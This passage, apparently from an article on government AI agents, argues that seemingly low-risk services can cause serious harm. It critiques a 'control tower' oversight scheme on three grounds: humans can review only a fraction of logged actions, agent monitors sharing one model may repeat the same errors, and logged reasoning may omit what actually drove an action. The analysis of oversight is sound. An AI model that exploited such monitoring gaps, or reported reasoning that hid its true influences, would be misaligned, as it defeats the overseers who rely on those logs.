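Low-risk services may be hard to separate from high-risk ones. Al Olama gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk service, but Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses legal residency because software can't interpret an employer's filings. Relins and Birks point out that a police incident summary may seem like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to act on a safeguarding concern. Similarly, an agent that only checks tax data could prompt an official to start an audit that ruins a small business.

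Al Olama said that every agent must connect to a "control tower", which logs its actions and "thoughts", and that people and other agents audit the agents continuously. People could examine only a small share of such a log. If the agents took a million actions a month and each action took a minute to review, the government would need more than 110 full-time reviewers. Most actions would therefore be checked only by another agent, which might make the same mistake if it ran on the same language model. The logged thoughts may also leave out what influenced an action, as Anthropic's researchers found with written reasoning.
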